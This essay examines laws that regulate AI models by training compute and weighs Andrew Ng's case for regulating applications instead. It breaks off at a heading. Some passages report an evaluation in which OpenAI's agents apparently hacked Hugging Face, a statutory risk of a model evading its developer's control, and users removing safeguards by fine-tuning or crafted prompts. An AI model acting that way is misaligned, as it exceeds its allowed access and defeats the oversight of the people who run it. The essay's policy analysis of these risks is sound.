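# The case against regulating AI by model size

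## What counts as size, and which laws use it

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that sets a size threshold for AI models, a fixed amount of training computation above which a model's developer owes extra duties. A bill in the US Congress would set a similar federal threshold. Most of the duties concern disclosure. A covered company must publish a safety plan, describe each new model when it is released, and report serious accidents to the authorities. Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers use computation, which is fairly easy to measure, as a proxy.

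The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, is among the best-known opponents of regulating AI by model size. Ng and others argue that computation is a poor measure of danger, that the rules overreact to whatever danger there is, that they slow innovation, and that they favour the companies already ahead. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others, but all four concern a threshold based on size, and "size" has more than one meaning.

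### Parameters and training compute

The models at issue are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is named for its 405 billion parameters. Meta also published the parameters, which makes Llama an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter.

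Training compute is a different quantity. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform in training the model, and its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A standard approximation gives it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by some number and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more, because the software has to trace the error back through the model's intermediate results and also to the parameters themselves. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the operations that relate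 distant parts of a long text to one another, but it is usually accurate enough to show which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, two-thirds more than Llama. But it is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks and only some of the blocks work on any given token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and only those belong in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Llama's total. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times the correct figure.

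Parameter count and training compute rank DeepSeek-V3 and Llama in opposite orders. A legal threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, while the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. The American laws use 10²⁶ FLOP, which neither model reaches. To reach it with the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train Llama on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times what it used.

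A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second, especially since writers use "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for both. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they run at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and a training run of Llama's size would take them about 110 days. Doubling the number of chips would cut the run to 55 days but leave the training compute unchanged, because the total depends on the model and only the speed depends on the machines. The same is true of thresholds set on each.

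Finally, inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. The model's parameters are no longer being adjusted, so each token takes only about two operations per active parameter. By this arithmetic, users will have used as much computation as the developer did in training once they have run three times as many tokens through the model as the training data contained. Inference compute also affects how capable a model is. A developer can have a model reason longer before answering, or produce many answers and pick the best, without adding to its training compute.

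### What the laws count

The laws all use training compute rather than parameter count as their trigger, and most combine it with a monetary threshold.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the wording that New York and Illinois later adopted almost unchanged. People in the field use "frontier model" loosely for a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The statute, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are whole-number arithmetic, and counting them stops developers from avoiding the threshold by switching number formats. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding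 good answers) or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

None of these rules counts inference compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU law and the 2023 US executive order and found no duty in either that applies to inference. The state definitions also list only training steps.

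Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others. That list does not include fine-tuning. Suppose a small firm takes an open-weight model already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and trains it a little further. The text does not settle whether the firm becomes a frontier developer. One could argue that it does, because the statutory total seems to include the original run as well as the firm's additions, or that it does not, because someone else did the original run.

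Seven American and European instruments have used or proposed a compute line:

| Instrument | Line | Main duties above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; separately, computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government; owners report large clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
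| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, a means of shutting the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
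| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: a transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: a published safety framework and risk assessments | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also register and pay for the supervising office | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
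| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; registration starts 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: continuing outside assessment | Bill, not enacted |

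The threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, on the reasoning that a model of genetic or protein sequences might help with a weapon at a much smaller scale. Its threshold for computing clusters was the one clear case of a threshold based on speed. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would pass 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

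Two official texts misprint the exponent in the compute threshold. The bill text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has "10✖26" operations, which taken literally is 260, and the state's web copy of the Illinois act has "1026". Nobody disputes that both mean 10²⁶. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives that figure for the federal bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* treats the Illinois, California and New York thresholds as the same.

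### What crossing a line brings

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines which developers must rebut the presumption, but evidence other than compute can decide how a model is classified. Developers of general-purpose models that use less compute still have documentation duties, though lighter ones.

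The American state laws have no such step. A model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, and its developer cannot rebut that by showing that the model is harmless. But compute alone triggers few obligations. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that earns less than $500 million a year mainly has to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

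The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with at least $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to the results, protects unreleased parameters from theft, and handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same list.

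Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

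The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

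This definition depends on the compute threshold, because only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. If a model just below the threshold, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, helped someone make a nerve agent, the deaths would fall outside the definition, however many there were. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. Because these statutes have no second test for models below the threshold, it matters a good deal how often compute fails to track danger.

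### The test of money

The money tests have changed over time. SB 1047, whose duties and liability rules divided the industry, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the state bills that followed as departing from its most controversial provisions, including developer liability. The first version of New York's RAISE Act kept the cost test, covering models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amended act adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

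Using revenue instead of training cost makes the second test about the company rather than the model. Training cost rises roughly in step with compute, so the older test mostly measured the same thing twice. Under a revenue test, two firms could train identical models at identical cost and owe quite different duties because one also earns revenue from advertising. The state laws therefore apply a model-based threshold first and a company-based threshold second. An objection to compute thresholds applies to the first, and only partly to the laws as a whole.

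The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, goes further in mixing measures of size. Its lowest tier depends on compute alone. A large frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, explains that the lowest tier was added because an earlier federal draft used only revenue, which would have let an investor-funded laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any obligations under the law. The bill closes that gap for transparency and incident reports, but not for the framework and the audit, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory with $3 billion in costs and no customers would stay in the lowest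 tier.

The bottom tier would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its use of one, after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The state laws contain no equivalent power. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would depend on evidence about the particular model, and compute would only determine which models the power covers. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause.

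The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Until Congress passes something like it, state laws set the American thresholds. The next changes may come from California, where the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and of the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company can know before training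 that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity, but it is less clear that outsiders can verify it, since the developer holds the records.

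## The case made by Andrew Ng and his allies

Ng has argued against size thresholds since the autumn of 2023, in interviews, in a statement to the US Senate, and in his letters for *The Batch*, the newsletter of his teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He has never presented the case as one formal argument, but it can be laid out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Danger lies in applications, not in the underlying technology. "Safety is a property of applications, not a property of technologies (or models)," Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), crediting the point to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view a language model is a technology, and a medical device or chat service built on it is an application.
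2. Training compute does not measure danger. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng called its use to determine risk "a flawed approach", because people can use a small model as well as a large one to give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control weapons.
3. Supporters of the rules overstate the catastrophes they cite. The same statement opens with a heading about "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".
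4. Duties on model building slow innovation, above all open-weight work. Ng told CNBC that he feared "reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source and stifle innovation", a remark reprinted in Newsio's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023). By "open source" he means open-weight models as well as ordinary free software.
5. The burden falls hardest on newcomers, which suits incumbents, the companies already established in the market. Ng told the senators that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep new entrants out.

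Ng concludes that governments should regulate applications, not the technology, with stricter rules for applications that reach more people.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Ng's conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. If danger arises only in applications, a rule on model building has the wrong target. The conclusion would then hold even if Ng were wrong about innovation (4), incumbents (5) and even catastrophe (3). Someone who accepted the first premise but took AI-assisted bioweapons very seriously would ask for stricter rules on biological products and weapons, which Ng already wants governments to regulate.

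Suppose instead that the first premise is false, because some models are dangerous before anyone has built a product with them. The second premise, that compute is a poor measure of danger, would still count against a size threshold. But the natural remedy would be to find a better test of the model, such as what it can do, rather than to regulate applications.

If models are dangerous in themselves and compute tracks that danger reasonably well, the first two premises fail, and Ng can argue only that a size threshold would do more harm than good. That argument needs the claim that the danger is small (3) and at least one of the claims about harm to innovation (4) or to competition (5). It needs both parts because a grave danger may justify a burdensome rule, and a small danger is no objection to a rule that imposes no burden. The argument could defeat a size threshold, but it would count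 equally against any other burdensome rule, including one on applications. The case against thresholds can therefore be supported in several independent ways, while the case for regulating applications instead depends almost entirely on the first premise.

Making rules stricter as reach grows also assumes that harm increases with the number of users. Ng defends this assumption with the example of disinformation, which can do more damage on a network of 100 million people than on a message board of 100. He adds that organisations with many users can usually afford to comply.

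Ng's version of the second premise is milder than the claim that compute does not measure danger. He compares AI models to electric motors and grants that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, but he says the application should worry us more. A defender of thresholds could accept this, since a proxy only has to be useful on average.

The fifth premise combines a claim about the effects of regulation with a claim about companies' motives. Ng told CNBC that over-regulating model size could hurt open source, which would probably help the technology giants. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, gives the same account of his view and describes the benefit to the giants as unintended. Elsewhere, Ng says that large companies are deliberately seeking this benefit. The conclusion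 depends only on the effect, since rules can help or hurt large companies regardless of what those companies lobbied for. The motive matters mainly to the third premise, because it gives a reason to discount the companies' own warnings.

### Ng's statements from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's report on the interview contrasted his view with a Center for AI Safety statement from that May, which compared the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Ng worried that such talk would lead to licensing, which he thought would crush innovation.

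At the end of that month President Biden signed the executive order with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Ng told CNBC that he was "quite concerned" about reporting requirements for models over a certain size. The order asked developers above the threshold for reports but did not require a licence, so part of his objection was to what might come next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and favoured the order, took it that way. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he agreed with Ng that later stages could go wrong and that a threshold left at 10²⁶ would apply to more and more systems. *The Batch*'s article *White House Moves to Regulate AI* found "much good" in the order but called foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) "the wrong focus".

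Two weeks later, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng sided with France and Germany, which had just objected to the parts of the draft EU AI Act that dealt with foundation models. He praised the draft's treatment of particular applications, such as software that sorts job applicants, but complained of "onerous reporting requirements" on the companies that build the underlying models. He also described a group in Washington that wanted to slow the release of open-source AI to keep it from hostile countries, rather than for the sake of market share. Ng shared some of their worry but thought that slowing releases would sacrifice too much progress.

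Ng's Senate statement of December 2023 is the only one of these pieces that contains all five premises. In it, he put the chance of one scenario for human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. He wanted the government to require more transparency from the largest platforms, and to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how likely each proposed catastrophe is. He also accepted that some risks are serious, and called the kind of mismatch between attacker and defender "realistic" in which a hostile state uses advanced AI to attack a regional bank that has no comparable means of finding its own weaknesses.

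In 2024 Ng turned to arguing against California's SB 1047. His June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, dealt mainly with liability. The bill could have made a developer liable if somebody used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, and Ng thought no developer could prevent that. Users can remove an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and they can trick closed models into harmful answers with specially written prompts. In a second letter that summer, in the issue of *The Batch* titled *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, he discussed how the bill would work. Developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of harms that leading researchers could not agree on. A new five-member board, which Ng expected lobbyists to target, could change the compute threshold for overseeing fine-tuned models, and small teams might then have to hire auditors.

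By late August the legislature had removed the bill's criminal penalty for perjury and exempted cheaper models from some requirements. Ng conceded in TIME that some amendments made the bill "less bad" but still called it a grave mistake. When Governor Newsom vetoed it, Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

The 2024 pieces rely mostly on the claims about applications (1) and innovation (4). They barely address whether more compute means more danger, and they mention the threshold mainly as something officials could change. The later state laws left out developer liability, Ng's main target in June, so his Senate statement applies to them more directly than his better-known campaign against SB 1047 does.

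On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary framework instead of requiring licences. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as the outcome of a brief period in which the administration considered licensing the most powerful models. Companies can give the government access to a frontier model for thirty days before release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*.

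Ng responded the same week in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's model Mythos had been a significant step forward in automatically finding vulnerabilities in code. He expected this to favour defenders in the long run, because they can repair the vulnerabilities they find, but he saw "a legitimate risk" that well-resourced attackers would exploit them first. He called the order a close call but "a reasonable compromise", and thanked several people for keeping it reasonable, including the presidential adviser David Sacks, who has also accused AI companies of regulatory capture.

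Ng's concession on risk is smaller than it looks, since he had described much the same mismatch between attackers and defenders in 2023. His acceptance of the framework is a bigger change, because officials would examine a model before release, when there may be no application to regulate. A strict reading of the first premise rules that out. The scheme was voluntary, which eased his objections about burden. Ng did not offer the order as a precedent for more rules. He compared the temptation to over-regulate AI with the hundreds of hours of training that many American states demand of commercial hair braiders. He suggested that a government unsure of striking the balance should slow down, writing that "often, no regulation will be better than over-regulation."

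In August Ng again questioned the motives of large AI laboratories, saying in an interview summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) that a handful of them had been "very loud voices of fear-mongering around AI". He argued that a company that has spent billions training a model finds it inconvenient when someone else releases a comparable one for free, and that regulation would impose a "high toll" that incumbents could absorb more easily than newcomers. On 17 September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported the interview but did not accept that there was a campaign, having found people imitating one another rather than coordinating. Ng's limited change of mind about policy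 still applied only to cybersecurity.

Ng has business interests on more than one side of the question. The note under his TIME essay lists him as founder of DeepLearning.AI, managing general partner of the investment firm AI Fund, executive chairman of LandingAI and chairman of Coursera. Companies that build products on other people's models gain when good models are free and lightly regulated, though they would also be subject to the rules on applications that Ng recommends. By mid-2024 he was also on the board of Amazon, an incumbent that had by then invested $4 billion in Anthropic, one of the laboratories whose warnings he distrusts. These interests are a reason to treat his claims about other people's motives with the same caution he asks for towards their claims, though they don't show whether his premises are true.

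### What his allies rely on

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, came closest to holding the whole position. Ng credits the distinction between technology and applications (1) to LeCun and himself. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports that LeCun also attacked the claims about extinction (3) in the days after Ng's Australian interview. That November he joined other technology executives and investors in an open letter to President Biden. According to Michael Borella's summary on the blog Patent Docs, they warned that the order would leave a few wealthy companies in control of AI (5), and urged the president to consider what open-source models do for competition and academic research (4). Meta, which published the Llama models, had an obvious stake in the point about open-source models.

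The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that fears of AI are exaggerated (3) and that incumbents support regulation out of self-interest (5). Its co-founder Marc Andreessen combined the two arguments in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared campaigners for AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition in the United States, who included sincere Baptists as well as bootleggers who stood to profit from the ban. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at the firm, called the Biden order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Martin Casado, a general partner, organised opposition to SB 1047, and Ng thanked him for it after the veto. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in how newcomers fare.

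Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the public argument over catastrophe (3) more recently. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, Revell (2026) reported that Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0% and preferred existing laws to new AI regulation. Someone could agree with him on both points without having a view on whether compute is a good measure.

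François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, compared limits on the size or compute of models to limits on the number of transistors in electronics, saying, "It's pointless and it won't age well" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). This supports the second premise. He also held the first, since he thought the technology needed no more regulation than databases do. But he was objecting to caps on size or compute, and the Biden order set none. Chollet was also worried about incumbents, and thought that monopolistic behaviour by some providers of language models might need regulation.

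Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in 2023, some months before the Biden order. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so the law should regulate uses (1), and that licensing models would concentrate power in a few companies (5). His argument did not depend on the catastrophic risks being overstated, because he thought that if AI does become enormously powerful, reserving the best models for a few companies and governments becomes more dangerous.

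## Regulating the technology or its applications

Ng's proposal to regulate applications depends on how he distinguishes them from the underlying technology. In his Senate statement, he described AI technology as software that has learned from data and may still be in a company's data centre, where engineers experiment with it but end users cannot use it. He called it "essentially a piece of math" at that stage. It becomes an application only when engineers build it into a product.

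Many of the EU AI Act's rules concern applications. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to their intended use and potential harm. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is in the high-risk tier. General-purpose models don't fit obviously into these tiers because they have no particular intended use when their training ends. The Act covers them in separate provisions, which Ng objected to when the Act was a draft.

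### The motor analogy

In Ng's main example, Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car, and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. Ng accepts that the larger motor can do more damage, but says someone could use either to build a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, power an armed drone or steer a nuclear weapon. He told the senators that governments should therefore regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors.

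Ng uses the example to argue that horsepower is a bad measure of danger and that no other measure of a motor alone would be better.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng used the analogy to argue against liability. He imagined a law that made a motor's manufacturer liable whenever anyone used the motor to cause harm. Manufacturers would close or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might stop some people from building guided bombs, but it would also deprive everyone else of blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. Regulators could instead examine each type of product, make it safe, and ban a few types, such as certain munitions.

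Size plays almost no part in this version, because unlimited liability would ruin the makers of small motors as well as large ones. The argument works well against SB 1047's liability clauses, as Ng understood them, but it has little force against a duty to publish a safety plan, which would not drive a motor maker out of business.

American courts already treat ordinary components much as Ng would like. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) describe the "component parts doctrine", under which the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part is defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product. They doubt the doctrine will work well for general-purpose models. A motor inside a blender is still recognisably the same motor, but when a second company fine-tunes a model and builds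 it into a service, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the additions. A court would have to work out whose changes led to the harm.

The analogy also makes a model seem further from its uses than it is. A motor is a small part of a guided bomb, and somebody has to design and build the rest, but a chat model will help with a task as soon as someone types a request. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the only application is the user's request, so there is no company between the model and the harm for a regulator to inspect.

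### Rules that do use engine power

The law makes more use of horsepower than Ng's example suggests. In the United States, a pilot needs extra training and an instructor's endorsement to command an aeroplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower. European Union countries license motorcyclists partly by power, with a limit of 11 kilowatts for the A1 licence, 35 kilowatts for the A2, and none for the full A. Power is an imperfect measure of risk, since many riders have died on small motorcycles and a careful rider may be safe on a large one. Lawmakers accept this because power is easy to check and a beginner's mistakes are, on average, more dangerous with a more powerful machine.

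These rules are evidence that a crude measure of power can be good enough for regulation. They do not weaken Ng's claim that regulators should deal with applications, because they apply to people who operate a known type of vehicle. A mechanic needs no endorsement to build a 300-horsepower engine. The nearest AI equivalent of the endorsement would be a qualification for running a large model in a hospital, which Ng could accept.

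Other rules do apply to the motor itself. The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for many electric motors between 1 and 500 horsepower. The Environmental Protection Agency limits exhaust from diesel engines in off-road machinery, with limits that vary by engine power. The manufacturer has to comply whether the engine ends up in a tractor or a generator. Regulators can write such rules without knowing the application because an engine produces exhaust and a motor wastes electricity in any machine. The analogy with motors therefore supports Ng only if AI models have no comparable danger that remains in whatever people build from them.

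### Whether safety can belong to a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the fullest argument that context is what makes a model dangerous. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link and cannot distinguish the request from ordinary office work or marketing, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

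Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with bioterrorism and disinformation, where an attacker can also keep the incriminating facts from the model. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should operate where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

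The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and several other failures, and they allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, since this gives up far less than refusing all emails would.

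That correction weakens the claim in the title. If a safeguard inside the model can be worth having even when the model lacks context, then whether to include it depends on how many legitimate requests it would block, which will differ by type of misuse. Cullen O'Keefe took a similar position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

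Even the strong form of the claim would not be enough to support Ng's position, because a model can have a dangerous ability regardless of context. A model that can break into unfamiliar computer systems has that ability whether a security company or a criminal is using it. The context determines whether anyone gets hurt, but the ability affects how badly. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outside experts to test for such abilities, to give defenders early warning, and wanted everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They thought policymakers had chosen the threshold of 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily", but their argument is against treating a model as safe because it has passed a test, which leaves room for duties on the companies that build models.

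Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, endorses regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development, but makes an exception for transparency requirements, which make up most of the duties in the American state laws.

Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Ng credits with the principle, conceded more in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to the serious risks that can arise during development and evaluation, before a model reaches the public, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They still favour defences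 against specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, over treating every uncontrolled agent as a catastrophe.

### What makes an input worth controlling

Governments control some materials before anyone has made a weapon from them. An American laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and the people who handle them must pass a security check. EU law bars members of the public from buying hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12 per cent without a licence, because bomb-makers can use concentrated solutions. Weaker solutions, which people use as disinfectant and hair bleach, remain on open sale. The strength of a solution does not reveal what its buyer intends, but the limit keeps the most dangerous solutions away from most people with little inconvenience to legitimate buyers.

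Few households need strong peroxide, but nearly everyone needs electric motors. Peroxide also supplies much of a bomb's destructive power, while a motor supplies almost none and a bomb-maker could easily use a different one. And an explosion is too sudden and final for the law to rely on punishing the bomber afterwards.

Wang and colleagues set similar conditions. They mostly agree with Ng, recommending that regulators look at what AI systems do and the consequences, but they would allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort. Such rules would be justified only if rules on uses were impractical for the risk in question, the harm was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They give the example of nuclear safety, where contamination lasts so long that governments restrict access to the materials themselves. They think catastrophic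 misuse of general-purpose AI could also qualify.

Critics also warn that when a technology is regulated, people switch to substitutes. European law on genetically modified crops applied to recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. The resulting crops may be no safer, and could be riskier. Restricting one method of producing something dangerous works only if the other methods are harder.

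Large AI models meet some of these conditions better than others. They have an enormous number of legitimate uses, which is a strong reason not to restrict access to them as governments restrict access to Ebola. Those uses are a much weaker reason not to make developers publish safety plans, since the public can still use the models. People who agree on everything else here still disagree about whether the evidence shows that the possible harm is severe and plausible enough.

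Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can control AI models for long. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, they argue that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons could be enforced, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To prevent biological attacks, they would control later steps, by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. Howard, the fast.ai co-founder, similarly suggested securing sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories.

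These opponents of restrictions on models accept controls on inputs, but would rather control physical inputs than digital ones. But physical controls have a gap because, as Wang and colleagues point out, AI might help someone make a biological weapon from readily available materials, which nobody screens or tracks. The few months that a control on models could gain would also be more valuable if defenders used them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point about time. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention and say that, done well, it could give defenders longer to prepare.

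### Models without an application

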